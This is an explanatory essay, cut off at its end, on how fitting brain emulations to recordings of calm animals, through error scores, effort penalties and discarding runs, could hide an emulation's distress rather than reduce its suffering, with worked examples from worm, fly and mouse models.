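# How fitting brain emulations to behavioral data can select against expressed distress

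## Brain emulations, their adjustable settings and signs of distress

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce a particular nervous system closely enough to behave as it does. Nobody has built one of a mouse, but suppose a team did, by scanning a mouse's brain, rebuilding the wiring in software and connecting it to a simulated body. When the team first runs the model, the virtual mouse squeals and thrashes in an empty, harmless cage. The original mouse never did that, so the team concludes that some of the model's settings are wrong. It spends some weeks adjusting them and rerunning the model, until the virtual mouse sits quietly, sniffs, grooms and eats, much as the original did. The team doesn't know whether the virtual mouse stopped suffering or only stopped showing it. The changes may have removed whatever was driving the squeals, or they may have weakened the path from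 that state to the voice and limbs.

### What a scan supplies and what it leaves open

A brain emulation reproduces its target's outputs by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail, whereas a simulation only has to match the outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The report's example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could write convincingly in that person's voice, but if you asked it about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, if a program played a recorded squeal whenever somebody pinched a virtual mouse's tail, the sound would be little evidence of pain, but a squeal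 produced by a working copy of the mouse's own pain circuits would be harder to dismiss.

To start making such a copy, technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, slice it into sections tens of nanometers thick, image the sections with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one section to the next. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes it as a large table of numbers, in which the entry $A_{ij}$ counts the synapses (the contact points where one neuron acts on another) from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. Some versions add a plus sign for connections that excite and a minus sign for those that inhibit.

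But the number of contacts doesn't measure the strength of a connection. The table lacks the current that each synapse passes on, the delay before it acts and the electrical properties of the receiving neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute these omissions to the microscope, which records shape very well but gives little sign of which transmitter a neuron releases or which receptors and ion channels it carries. Those molecules determine how strong a connection is and how readily a neuron fires.

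Neurons are also affected by neuromodulators, substances that act outside the wiring and alter how neurons respond, sometimes across whole regions and for hours. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 300 neurons, but its genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, one family of neuromodulators. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Randi and colleagues (2023), who switched on neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how the signal spread between 23,433 pairs of them. Signals often took routes that the wiring diagram didn't predict, because neurons were also signaling outside their synapses. Most current models omit this chemistry. This omission matters here because fear and pain relief in mammals depend heavily on neuromodulators, including the body's own opioids, which are neuropeptides.

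Each of these unknowns becomes a parameter, an adjustable number in the model, such as the strength of a connection or the firing threshold of a neuron. A person or an algorithm has to set its value. The crudest way is to use the same value for nearly everything. Shiu and colleagues did this in 2024 for the whole fly brain, as Mineault explains. They gave every neuron the same threshold, baseline voltage and delay, and set the strength of each connection to its synapse count times one constant, $w_{ij} = kA_{ij}$, finding $k$ by trial and error. The model worked surprisingly well, predicting which neurons respond to a given stimulus and identifying pathways for feeding and grooming.

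Wiring alone is unlikely to be enough to emulate a mouse brain. Fly brains are wired much alike, and the wiring largely determines how they function, whereas in the mammalian cortex a good deal depends on what the individual has learned. A mouse emulation would therefore need many values that no scan supplies. Its builders would have to get them by fitting, which means choosing parameters so that the model's output matches recorded data. Those data can be firing rates, spike timing, responses to stimulation or, once the model has a body, the animal's behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues report that passive recordings of neural activity are often not enough to determine a single set of parameters. Different sets can match the same data and still produce different results for anything that wasn't recorded.

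### How far emulation has come by late 2026

Working models of worms and flies exist, but they are partial. The best worm models crawl in a realistic zigzag. For the fly, Google Research's post *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026) presents a complete map of a male's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. It contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems declared that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains that the brain model chose among walking, grooming and feeding through a few hand-picked neurons, and ready-made controllers in the virtual body did the rest. It adds that a short script of if-then rules would have produced much the same video. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's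 team showed a network based on a *worm's* connectome walking a fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, so lifelike movement is poor evidence that a model reproduces the animal's brain. No emulation of a mouse or a human exists, and the largest finely mapped pieces of mouse and human cortex measure about a cubic millimeter each. Nor has anyone shown that a present model suffers. Mineault says flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, said that nobody knows what the company's fly experiences, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). Mineault seems right about models this crude, though the claim will become somewhat less convincing as builders replace the crude parts.

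### Suffering, expressed distress and internal markers

To say that an emulation is "in distress" runs together several things that fitting can pull apart.

Suffering is a felt bad state, so an emulation can suffer only if it feels anything. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) suggests that evolution has made some states aversive, so that an animal in one of them is driven to escape it, and that suffering may follow when something inside or outside the animal stops it from acting on that drive. For example, a mouse on a hot plate can end the bad state by jumping off, but the state continues if it can't jump. On this account, calming an emulated mouse by damping its urge to move could make it suffer, because it may still find its state aversive but no longer be able to act on that.

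Expressed distress is the set of outward signs that normally accompany suffering, such as cries, flight, grimaces and writhing, or complaints if the emulation is of a person. Observers see these signs, and recordings of behavior contain them. A vet can rely on them, up to a point, because nobody has altered the connection between the animal's pain and its behavior.

An internal marker is a measurement inside the system, such as activity in pain-related circuits, that tracks a bad state without relying on outward behavior. Such markers are easier to measure in an emulation, where anyone with access can log every variable, than in a living mouse, where recording deep in the brain requires surgery and reaches only a small share of the cells. But a marker is still indirect evidence of a bad state. Researchers learn what a circuit's activity means by studying living animals, in which it accompanies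 injury and falls after painkillers, and then apply that interpretation to the model. The interpretation holds only to the extent that the model's circuit does the same job as the animal's, and a circuit whose parameters were set by fitting may not.

### Whether software could suffer at all

This matters only if an emulation can feel something. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) lays out the main arguments for and against this possibility. Tyler Bancroft argued in 2013 that people have to consider that a simulated brain might be conscious. His argument starts from the view, general among neuroscientists, that consciousness is a property or product of the brain, which processes information through the combined activity of its cells. Because cells obey the laws of physics, he argued, mathematics can describe them as precisely as anyone likes, and computers can solve the equations.

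Even this modest conclusion depends on a premise that the steps don't establish, which is that reproducing the brain's activity is enough to reproduce the experience. The premise rests on functionalism, the philosophical view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, whatever the system is made of. If functionalism is true, there is a strong case that emulations of animals that can suffer can suffer too. A living mouse suffers because of what its circuits do, and a good emulation has circuits that do the same. There is no comparable case for a chatbot that types "ouch", because nobody made it by copying the internal workings of anything.

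Eric Mandelbaum rejects the premise. His argument, as Chomanski reports it, is that consciousness might depend on the brain's particular hardware, for instance on the way neurons keep converting information between electrical and chemical form. If so, a model that treats each neuron as a unit with a threshold would copy the brain at the wrong level, and an emulation would need detail below the single cell to have any chance of feeling something. A more sweeping objection is that no simulation can feel pain, just as simulated rain can't make anyone wet. The usual reply is that simulating some processes does reproduce them, since a simulated adding machine really adds. The disagreement is over whether pain is more like rain or more like addition, and people's intuitions about this differ.

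No behavioral test will settle whether emulations are conscious, because an accurate emulation of a mouse would squeal at a pinch either way. Chomanski leaves the question open and assumes that conscious emulations are likely enough to deserve serious ethical thought. The same assumption makes sense here. If the skeptics are right, neither the thrashing mouse nor the quiet mouse feels anything, and the team has done no harm by adjusting one into the other. If they are wrong, the team may have hidden an animal's suffering from the only people who could stop it. Thomas Metzinger, Sander Beckers and John Basl have raised a similar worry about artificial minds in general, that researchers could create suffering through an engineering error and not know it because they can't tell what the system feels.

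### What Sandberg proposed in 2014

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) asks how people should act given the uncertainty. It proposes a principle of analogy for the treatment of virtual animals. As quoted by BioEdge, the principle is to assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and to treat it accordingly. By this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the emulated tail.

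In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said he expected no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it, so he recommended a "better safe than sorry" approach. This could mean giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving the pain systems out of the model.

Leaving out pain systems and using virtual painkillers are both sensible measures, but each has a drawback. An emulation without pain systems is no longer a faithful copy. It wouldn't protect an injured paw or learn to avoid a shock, and a laboratory that wanted to study either behavior would have to put the pain back. A virtual painkiller keeps the circuits but changes a parameter, perhaps to weaken the response of the neurons that carry pain signals. The team also changed a parameter in its thrashing mouse. From outside, a change that relieves pain looks the same as one that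 only suppresses its expression, so calling the change a painkiller doesn't show that it relieves pain.

Live Science also reports Sandberg's hope that a human emulation would help answer the question, because researchers could ask it whether it felt conscious and whether it was in pain. Its answers would be much less informative if its builders had already adjusted it, or discarded earlier versions, until it stopped complaining. Sandberg expected that early scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations, which their makers would have a duty to look after. These emulations are the most likely to behave abnormally, and therefore the most likely to be corrected or discarded during fitting. They also could not object effectively because, as Sandberg notes in a passage that Chomanski quotes, anybody with access to the system can erase or change the data that make up an emulation's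 mental states.

The builders of a mouse emulation can select against expressed distress without any bad motive. They want a model that matches the animal, and they have some incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering whether or not they believe software can suffer. At the end, they can report that expressed distress fell from a great deal to almost none. But expressed distress depends both on how much the emulation suffers and on how much outward distress a given amount of suffering produces, which can be called its expression gain. Lowering either one reduces expressed distress. If the gain falls far enough, expressed distress can fall even while suffering increases. The drop in expressed distress therefore doesn't show whether fitting changed the emulation's suffering or its expression gain.

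## How emulations are fitted to behavior and which runs are kept

To fit a model, its builders pick recordings of the animal and write a formula that scores how far the model's output is from those recordings. Then they run the model, score it, change it or discard it, and run the next version, often thousands of times. Computers do most of this work, but people choose the recordings, the formula and the score at which the search stops, and different choices can produce a different model.

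Nobody screened the models described below for distress. They model crawling worms, pieces of fly and mouse brain, and flies that walk with a lot of help. But researchers built them with the methods that the team with the thrashing mouse would use, and in some cases reported how many candidates they rejected and why.

### From recordings to an error score

Zanichelli and colleagues explain that builders use recordings twice, first to set the parameters and then to judge the result. In *Potential role of a ventral nerve cord central pattern generator*, Olivares, Izquierdo and Beer (2018) matched a model of a small repeating piece of the worm's nerve cord to features of the worm's neural activity. Their later model, in *A Neuromechanical Model of Multiple Network Rhythmic Pattern Generators for Forward Locomotion* (2021), has a body, so they could match it to crawling. They took two targets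 from earlier studies of worms on agar gel, where the worms moved forward at about 0.22 millimeters per second and bent back and forth about 0.44 times per second.

The builders then need a formula, called an error function, that turns all the mismatches into one number. A common choice is a weighted sum of squared differences:

$$E(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(m_i(\theta)-a_i\bigr)^2$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of parameter values, $a_i$ is the animal's value for feature $i$ (its speed, say), $m_i(\theta)$ is the model's value for the same feature, and $w_i$ is the weight the builders give that feature. A perfect match has an error of zero. Squaring the differences makes too fast count the same as too slow, and it makes one large miss add more to the error than several small ones with the same total.

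The choice of weights can determine which virtual worm fits best. If a team fits to the two numbers above with both weights set to 1, a worm that bends at the right rate but crawls at half speed has an error of $(0.11-0.22)^2=0.0121$. A worm that crawls at the right speed but bends only 0.33 times per second has the same error. If the team instead wants equal percentage misses to count equally, it raises the weight on speed to 4. The slow crawler's error then rises to 0.0484, so the slow bender fits better. Neither choice of weights is a mistake, and the worm data don't favor one over the other.

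A feature that the builders leave out has a weight of zero, so its value doesn't affect the error. For example, a virtual worm scored only on speed and bending rate can still match the data while crawling in tight circles. If a mouse team includes squeals per minute, squealing more than the real mice did adds to the error like any other mismatch.

### Ways of searching

Once there is a score, a person or an algorithm has to propose new parameter values, and the simplest way is by hand. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) simulated the complete wiring of two fruit flies, one female and one male, as networks of about 160,000 neurons each. Muñoz Arias set the strength of a single synapse, a free parameter, to the largest value that kept activity selective, 0.275 millivolts in the female and 0.18 in the male. Tuning by hand works when there are one or two numbers to set. With dozens of parameters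 that affect one another, a person will miss most of the possible combinations and may not remember afterwards why a particular value looked right.

Evolutionary search imitates natural selection. The computer starts with random parameter lists, then runs and scores a model for each. It gives the better-scoring lists more offspring, mixes pairs of lists, adds small random changes and scores the new generation. Because the method uses only the score, it works even if the model's spikes, muscles and friction are too complicated to analyze on paper. It is slow because every candidate needs its own simulation.

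Gradient-based tuning is much faster when it is available. The computer works out how the error would change if each parameter went up slightly, then moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla E(\theta)$$

where $\nabla E$ collects those slopes and $\eta$ is the size of the step. This is how engineers train artificial neural networks, and it can handle millions of parameters. But the error has to change fairly smoothly with the parameters, which is awkward for neurons that either fire or don't. The search can also settle in a valley that is not the lowest one, so different starting points can end at different models.

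Hand adjustment, evolution and gradients usually end with a best answer or a few of them. Simulation-based inference returns a range of plausible parameter sets, with a probability for each region of the range. It starts from a prior distribution $p(\theta)$, which describes what values are reasonable before anyone looks at the target data $a$, and aims for the posterior distribution

$$p(\theta\mid a)\propto p(a\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$$

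For a complicated simulator, nobody can calculate $p(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ would produce the animal's data. In the simplest workaround, the computer draws parameter sets from the prior, runs the model with each and keeps those whose output falls within a set distance of the data. Newer versions train a neural network on many pairs of parameters and outputs to estimate the posterior directly. Of all the methods, this one best shows the range of parameters consistent with the data, but builders who want a single emulation still have to pick one from that range.

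### Changing a model and choosing among models

Tuning changes a model's parameters to bring its output closer to the target, while run selection determines which models the builders keep without changing them. A team can even select among runs with the same parameters, because random noise and different starting states can make one run lively and another sluggish.

Run selection can only choose among existing candidates, whereas tuning can reach settings that none of them had. If all 100 of a team's virtual mice squeal, discarding some won't produce a quiet one. The discarded models have also already run, so if emulations can suffer, deleting them ends any suffering but doesn't undo what they already felt.

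In practice, projects mix tuning and selection. Evolutionary search selects candidates within each generation and then alters copies of them. Projects that tune with gradients often repeat the tuning many times and concentrate on the best results. The worm and fly-vision projects described below both tuned first and selected afterwards.

### Crawling worms: 160 searches, 15 models

The 2021 worm model is the best example of fitting to behavior, because Olivares and colleagues evolved its parameters based on how a simulated body moved and reported what they filtered out. They asked whether the worm's nerve cord could produce crawling without feedback from stretch sensors and without neurons that pulse on their own. Their virtual worm has 50 body segments, with 24 muscles along its back and 24 along its belly. Seven identical groups of motor neurons drive the muscles.

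The wiring follows the anatomy, but the strengths of the connections are unknown. For connections between motor neurons, the researchers also used the search to determine whether each one excites or inhibits. Giving every neuron its own values would have taken about 300 parameters. The researchers reduced this to 44 by making the seven groups identical. Of these, 28 describe the neurons and their links to muscle, 15 describe connections between neurons, and one sets how muscle force declines toward the tail.

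They used a fitness score, which rises toward 1 as the match improves. The part for speed is

$$F_2=1-\frac{|\bar V-V_a|}{V_a}$$

where $\bar V$ is the model's average speed and $V_a$ is the worm's 0.22 millimeters per second, so a half-speed worm gets 0.5. The other part, $F_1$, is high when two classes of motor neuron fire rhythmically at the worm's bending rate. The final score is the product of the two, which means that excellent speed can't make up for a bad rhythm. None of the factors can exceed 1, so any model with a product above 0.95 has both its speed and its rhythm within 5 percent of the target.

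Simulating the whole body is expensive, so the search began with a single group of neurons and moved it into the body only once its rhythm scored above 0.99. The researchers ran 160 searches from different random starts, each with its own evolving population. Of these, 104 ended with a model above 0.95 and 56 didn't. They then put the 104 winners through three filters, using features that had played no part in the score:

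- Cutting the link from the "B" motor neurons to the muscles had to bring the worm below 20 percent of normal speed, and cutting the link from the "A" neurons had to leave it above 20 percent, roughly as experiments on real worms suggest. 74 models passed.
- The bending wave had to be between 0.4 and 0.9 body lengths long, with stronger bends near the head than near the tail. 30 passed.
- The worm had to crawl fairly straight, without curving more tightly than a circle of 1 millimeter radius. 77 passed.

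Only 15 models passed all three filters. Another 89 crawled at the right speed and rhythm but were rejected for something else, including 27 that curved too much. If passing one filter had nothing to do with passing another, about 16 models would have passed all three, so a model that was realistic in one of these respects was apparently not much more likely to be realistic in the others.

The 15 did well on at least one further test. When the researchers paralyzed the front of each simulated worm, the rear kept bending, as it does in live animals. But in live animals the head and tail can also bend at different rates. The models can't reproduce this because all their neural groups are identical, an assumption that made the search computationally feasible.

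### Different circuits behind the same crawl

The 15 surviving model worms behave much alike but have surprisingly different circuits. Most synapses are excitatory in only seven of them, and each of the six synapses compared is excitatory in at least one model. Nine models rely on a single kind of gap junction (a direct electrical contact between neurons) to keep the neural groups in step, though not all on the same kind. Three models have several kinds that can each do this alone, and the other three need several kinds working together.

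Olivares and colleagues analyzed three of the nine simpler models. In two of them, the front of the worm sets the timing for the rear, and in the third, the rear sets the timing for the front, but all three crawl forward with a wave that runs from head to tail. Across the nine, the delay between two particular neurons within a group varied widely, averaging 154 degrees of a cycle with a standard deviation of 110. The delay from one group to the next, which moves the worm, averaged 54 degrees with a standard deviation of only 9.

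Part of the explanation is that the search had 44 parameters to set and only a handful of conditions to meet. A handful of conditions can typically fix only a handful of parameter combinations, which leaves about 40 directions in which the parameters can vary without spoiling the match. The filters remove some of that freedom, but far from all of it.

Parameters can also compensate for one another. Suppose a signal of size 1 passes through two connections in a row, with strengths 2 and 3, and comes out as 6. Strengths of 6 and 1 give the same output. Recordings of the output can't distinguish the two circuits, although the neuron in the middle is three times as active in the second. Suffering and expression gain may combine in a similar way.

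Fitting to behavior does give some information about the inside. In all 15 model worms, the rhythm came from the same small circuit of three neuron types on the back side of the nerve cord, though two of them also had another source. Behavior and the wiring diagram together narrowed the possibilities a good deal, but didn't determine which end of the worm controlled the rhythm.

### Fly vision: does a better score mean a better model?

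The worm project doesn't show whether higher-scoring models are also more accurate internally, because there were few recordings to compare them with. Fly vision offers better evidence. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) modeled 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections taken from the connectome. Neurons of the same type shared their settings, which left 734 free parameters. Many neurons at this stage of a fly's vision don't fire spikes, so the model could reasonably approximate their activity with smoothly varying voltages, which made gradient-based tuning possible.

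The team trained the network to estimate motion, rather than to match behavior or neural activity. They showed it clips from the animated film *Sintel* and adjusted the 734 parameters to improve its estimates of how things moved in each clip, which a small decoding network read out. They reasoned that this part of the fly's brain evolved to detect motion, so a network with the fly's wiring that gets good at detecting motion may end up working as the fly's does. Because they hadn't used neural recordings in the fitting, they could use them afterwards to check the result.

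The team tuned 50 models and focused on the ten with the lowest error at the task. These ten agreed well with results from 26 earlier studies. Biologists have established whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light coming on or going off, and the typical prediction among the models was correct for all 32. The single best model was correct for 30.

Across the ensemble, models with lower error tended to match the real neurons better. The correlation between low error and realistic motion tuning was 0.60, so differences in error account for roughly a third of the differences in realism. This is good evidence that selecting models by error can help, but it still leaves a lot to chance. In real flies, for example, T4c cells respond to upward motion. The models fell into three clusters for this cell type. Those that correctly preferred upward motion had an average error of 5.297, compared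 with 5.316 for those that preferred downward motion and 5.357 for those with no preference. The first two averages differ by less than half a percent, so someone selecting only by error could easily have picked a model that preferred downward motion.

When Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the models whose T4c cells preferred upward motion, two other cell types that feed into T4c also had the right roles. In the models with the opposite preference, those two cell types had swapped roles. One well-chosen recording from inside the brain can therefore distinguish models that perform almost equally well but differ internally. A mouse team could do something similar with an internal marker of pain if it had a recording from the living animal to compare with.

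### Mouse cortex and runaway activity

The closest thing to a mouse emulation is a model of a patch of mouse visual cortex that Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute published in 2020. Arkhipov, Billeh and colleagues (2020), at the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, describe two versions, one with simplified neurons and one with biophysically detailed ones. The team took connection probabilities, synaptic strengths and signal delays from a survey of published experiments, fitted the visual input to recordings from live mice, and also tested the model's activity against recordings. *Modeling circuit mechanisms of opposing cortical responses to visual flow perturbations* later used the simplified version, which has 230,924 neurons, to study what happens when the visual scene suddenly starts to move.

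A patch of cortex has no body, so there is no behavior to fit, but a modeler can still reject versions that fire abnormally. Excitatory neurons that excite one another can set off activity that never dies down, somewhat like a seizure. Mice in ordinary vision experiments aren't having seizures, so a version with such activity would match the recordings badly and would be an obvious candidate for rejection.

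Muñoz Arias found that about 7,900 neurons in a female fly's network kept themselves active, and that smell didn't work until two edits stopped this. One edit corrected the sign of some connections, and the other deleted a pathway in the part of the brain that handles odor. Both edits are disclosed and labeled, and they seem sensible for a fly that can't smell. A similar edit would be harder to judge in a mouse, because some normal states, including fear, also outlast the event that triggered them. Persistent activity could be a fault in the model or a faithful copy of a frightened animal.

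### What the 2026 flies fit and what people wired by hand

The embodied flies of 2026 are the closest thing so far to an emulated animal that people can watch, but most of what looks lifelike in them comes from outside the connectome, as Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals between the virtual body and the brain model. A few hand-picked neurons stand in for the more than 1,000 descending neurons that carry commands from a real fly's brain to the rest of its body. The team also set by hand how strongly a given stimulus excites the sensory neurons and how far a given neuron turns the fly. Vision is running, but the company calls it somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does.

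The engineers did fit the walking controller to behavior, by training it to imitate real flies. Such a controller would probably keep producing tidy steps whatever else happened in the brain model.

*The cyborg fly* makes it easier to separate what the wiring does from what the engineered parts do, because each engineered part is labeled and can be switched off. With those parts off, the wiring made the fly extend its mouthparts toward sugar and stiffen a leg when it was pushed, but the fly couldn't hold its body up and tipped over when it tried to use all six legs. Muñoz Arias added a ready-made controller for walking and a trained one for flight. Muñoz Arias also rebuilt another group's fly, which had seemed to use its connectome to steer by smell, and found that a hand-written rule did the steering and the network contributed a single number.

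*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) avoided fitting altogether. It built a network of 172,433 neurons, kept every parameter at the value published for an earlier brain model, and recorded where the result agreed with known biology and where it failed. This is a good way to find out what the wiring explains. The paper also notes that controllers for other virtual flies have been either written by hand or trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself toward those that earn more reward.

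A popular video shows a fly brain playing the game Beat Saber well, but according to Mineault, its creator said that the system was overtrained on one music track and didn't work on others.

### How much behavior anybody checks

Most brain models have had little behavioral testing. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a short companion to the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, compares 12 landmark simulations on ten biological dimensions and finds strong modeling of connections but limited behavioral validation. The full report scores many more models and finds none that does well on every dimension.

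Worm models have so far reproduced only limited behavior. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, compares the movements of its virtual worm with tracking data from real worms, but it has reproduced only basic locomotion. BAAIWorm, from 2024, covers 136 of the worm's 300 neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its builders adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons' activity roughly matched those in recordings, and the model reproduced a zigzag crawl toward an attractive chemical. Another 2024 project trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead, but it did not model behavior.

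Behavior needs a body and an environment, and both take a lot of work to simulate. Recording neurons while an animal moves freely is also difficult. As a result, nobody has yet fitted a whole-brain emulation to an animal's full range of behavior, and most of the problems with doing so have yet to come up.

There is also no agreed test for emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues criticize this lack of standard criteria and want future ones to cover embodied behavior and responses to controlled disturbances. Olivares and colleagues published their targets and cutoffs, so others can dispute their choices. Other builders have been less open. Reviewers of *The digital sphinx*, the paper on the worm-brained fly, pointed out that the private-company claims it addressed came with no paper, no code repository and little disclosure of method. Until there is a standard, a team that emulates a mouse will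 have to decide for itself which behaviors count as normal, how much weight to give each one, and how far a run can stray before the team discards it.

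## How signs of distress come to count as errors

The argument that fitting selects against expressed distress goes as follows:

1. The recordings that builders fit to come mostly from calm, healthy animals.
2. Some of the versions they try show more distress than those animals did.
3. The extra distress worsens a version's score, or makes the team or its software more likely to discard it.
4. Builders keep the versions that score well and aren't discarded.
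5. So the emulations they keep are those that show the least distress.

The fourth premise more or less describes what fitting is. The others need evidence. Nobody has fitted a mouse emulation, so the evidence has to come from how laboratories record living animals and from virtual animals whose bodies are controlled by artificial neural networks.

### Calm animals in the recordings

Researchers often clamp a mouse's head while recording from its brain so that the microscope or electrodes stay still. The clamp is very stressful for a mouse that isn't used to it, so researchers accustom the mouse to it over several days and start recording once the mouse has settled down. In *Active and passive touch are differentially represented in the mouse somatosensory thalamus*, the experimenters lengthened the sessions from 5 minutes to 60, continuing until the mice were whisking but "otherwise calm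 in the setup without excessive body movements". In *The protocol for mesoscopic wide-field optical imaging in mice*, the aim is also for the mouse to be calm while its head is clamped. In *Atypical cortical feedback underlies failure to process contextual information*, the researchers also dropped any trial in which the platform under the mouse moved up or down by more than a quarter of a millimeter on average.

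Some laboratories screen out quiet distress too. In *Social Ultrasonic Vocalization in Awake Head-Restrained Mouse*, a mouse counted as habituated only when it groomed, ran on its wheel and didn't freeze. All this is good for the mice, and much of their calm is probably real. But it leaves a team collecting such recordings with few examples of distressed mice.

Recordings of movement can also contain few signs of distress. In *MIMIC-MJX*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a virtual rat on 842 five-second clips of rats moving freely, including walking, rearing and grooming. A rat that is left alone has little reason to flee or writhe, so such clips may show little distress even though nobody seems to have picked them for calm. Researchers may also leave out behavior for technical reasons. For their virtual worm, Zhang and colleagues left out omega turns, tight bends that worms often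 make when escaping, because the tracking software handles those postures badly.

For human emulations, whether signs of distress count as errors depends on which tests the builders use. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes a large battery that covers memory, language, planning, dexterity and social skills. The battery even includes questionnaires about mystical experiences, but no test of pain or distress.

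So the first premise is true of the recordings that builders would most easily get, but not of all recordings, because pain and fear researchers deliberately record animals that are hurt or frightened.

### Emma and the dysfunctional stages

There is less evidence that badly fitted versions look distressed. A wrong parameter can leave a virtual mouse limp and silent as easily as it can make it thrash. Muñoz Arias's fly, for instance, just tipped over without its added controllers. But the argument depends only on some candidates showing extra distress, and a search through thousands of them will probably produce some.

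*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes what this could be like for a human emulation. In its fictional scenario, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind has already emulated flies, mice and monkeys. It then builds a human emulation named Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, setting many of her parameters to averages across their brains. The result barely works, so the company adjusts the connections and other parameters by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, Emma's thinking resembles dreaming or psychosis. It becomes coherent only after another million years or so.

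From then on, the company works on Emma's goals. When she makes a choice the company doesn't want, it erases her memory, changes some parameters and tests her again. Later, the software automatically removes any pattern of thought or behavior that a human overseer flags as a problem. Bradley and Saad count suffering among ten ways the company plausibly wrongs Emma. They include both the suffering caused by painful training signals and the strain of being confused and mentally impaired, which could come from the fitting itself.

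Bradley and Saad say that the story isn't a forecast, and parts of it are more extreme than a mouse project would be. An average of thousands of brains is a much worse starting point than a scan of one mouse, so a mouse emulation's dysfunctional stages might be far shorter. It is also unclear what Emma would show during her own early stages, since at first she may not have beliefs or desires, let alone complaints. Still, modelers already adjust parameters by trial and error, and nobody has suggested a way to get from a scan to a working emulation without going through versions that work badly.

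### Thrashing in an error function

The simplest way for distress to count against an emulation is through a mismatch with calm recordings. Suppose a team scores virtual mice in an empty cage on three features: walking speed, how often the paws change direction, and time spent grooming. It adds up squared errors as before, weighted so that equal percentage misses count equally:

$$E=\sum_i\left(\frac{m_i-a_i}{a_i}\right)^2$$

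Again, $m_i$ is the model's value and $a_i$ is the animal's. Two candidates match the real mouse perfectly for 54 minutes of every hour. For the other six minutes, one thrashes on the spot, its paws changing direction 20 times a second, while the other sits hunched and motionless in a corner.

| | Real mouse | Thrashes for 6 minutes | Sits hunched for 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (cm per second) | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
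| Paw direction changes per second | 4 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Grooming (minutes per hour) | 12 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Error | 0 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

This formula has no term for distress, but the thrashing mouse has six times the error of the hunched one. Most of the difference comes from the paws. Hunching can also be a sign of pain in mice, so a search using these features would favor quiet distress over violent distress. A team that thought of it could change this by scoring the time a mouse spends motionless.

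Recordings of calm animals can also limit what a virtual animal can do. Zhang and colleagues froze the part of their controller that had learned to move like the recorded rats, and trained a new network to steer it at different target speeds. The virtual rat never exceeded about 0.6 meters per second, roughly two standard deviations above the average speed in the clips. A network trained without recordings reached 2.0 meters per second, though with an unnatural, jittery gait. A virtual rat fitted to clips of calm rats might therefore be unable to bolt when it had reason to.

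### Penalties on effort and activity

Some penalties apply to a movement whether or not the real animal made it. Zhang and colleagues reward their virtual animals for matching the recorded pose and then subtract three costs:

$$\lambda_1\lVert u_t\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert u_t-u_{t-1}\rVert^2+\lambda_3\,c_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the list of commands to the joints or muscles at time $t$, and each $\lambda$ is a weight. The first penalty rises with the size of the commands and the second with how suddenly they change. The third, $c_t$, rises with the mechanical power of the movement, up to a cap. A command that flips between +1 and −1 at every step gets the same size penalty as one that stays at +1, but the flipping adds a penalty of 4 per step before weighting. Thrashing involves large commands, sudden changes and a lot of power, so all three penalties are high.

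The engineers have good reasons for these penalties. Many combinations of muscle forces produce the same movement, and animals presumably don't waste much effort, so penalizing effort helps pick out a plausible combination. *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics* (2025) tried a grid of penalty weights and looked for those that best reproduced both the mouse's joint movements and the electrical recordings from its muscles.

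The effort penalty always favors gentler movement. A virtual rat that exactly copied a recorded rat's thrashing would still be penalized for the effort. The reward for matching a feature has the form $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance from the recording and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward falls off. The curve is nearly flat around a perfect match, so a slightly gentler copy loses almost no reward and receives a smaller penalty. The highest-scoring copy will therefore tend to be a little calmer than the recorded rat, even when the data include the thrashing.

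Some training methods also penalize neural activity. *Bullet Trains* (2026) describes one for networks of spiking neurons that lowers the voltage of neurons that fire too much and raises it in those that fire too little. In an emulated mouse, this could quiet a pain circuit that was stuck on, which might well reduce suffering. But it could also do harm if the builders set the same minimum activity for every neuron, because the method would then push neurons that should fire only when the mouse is hurt toward firing when it is calm.

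### Stopping rules

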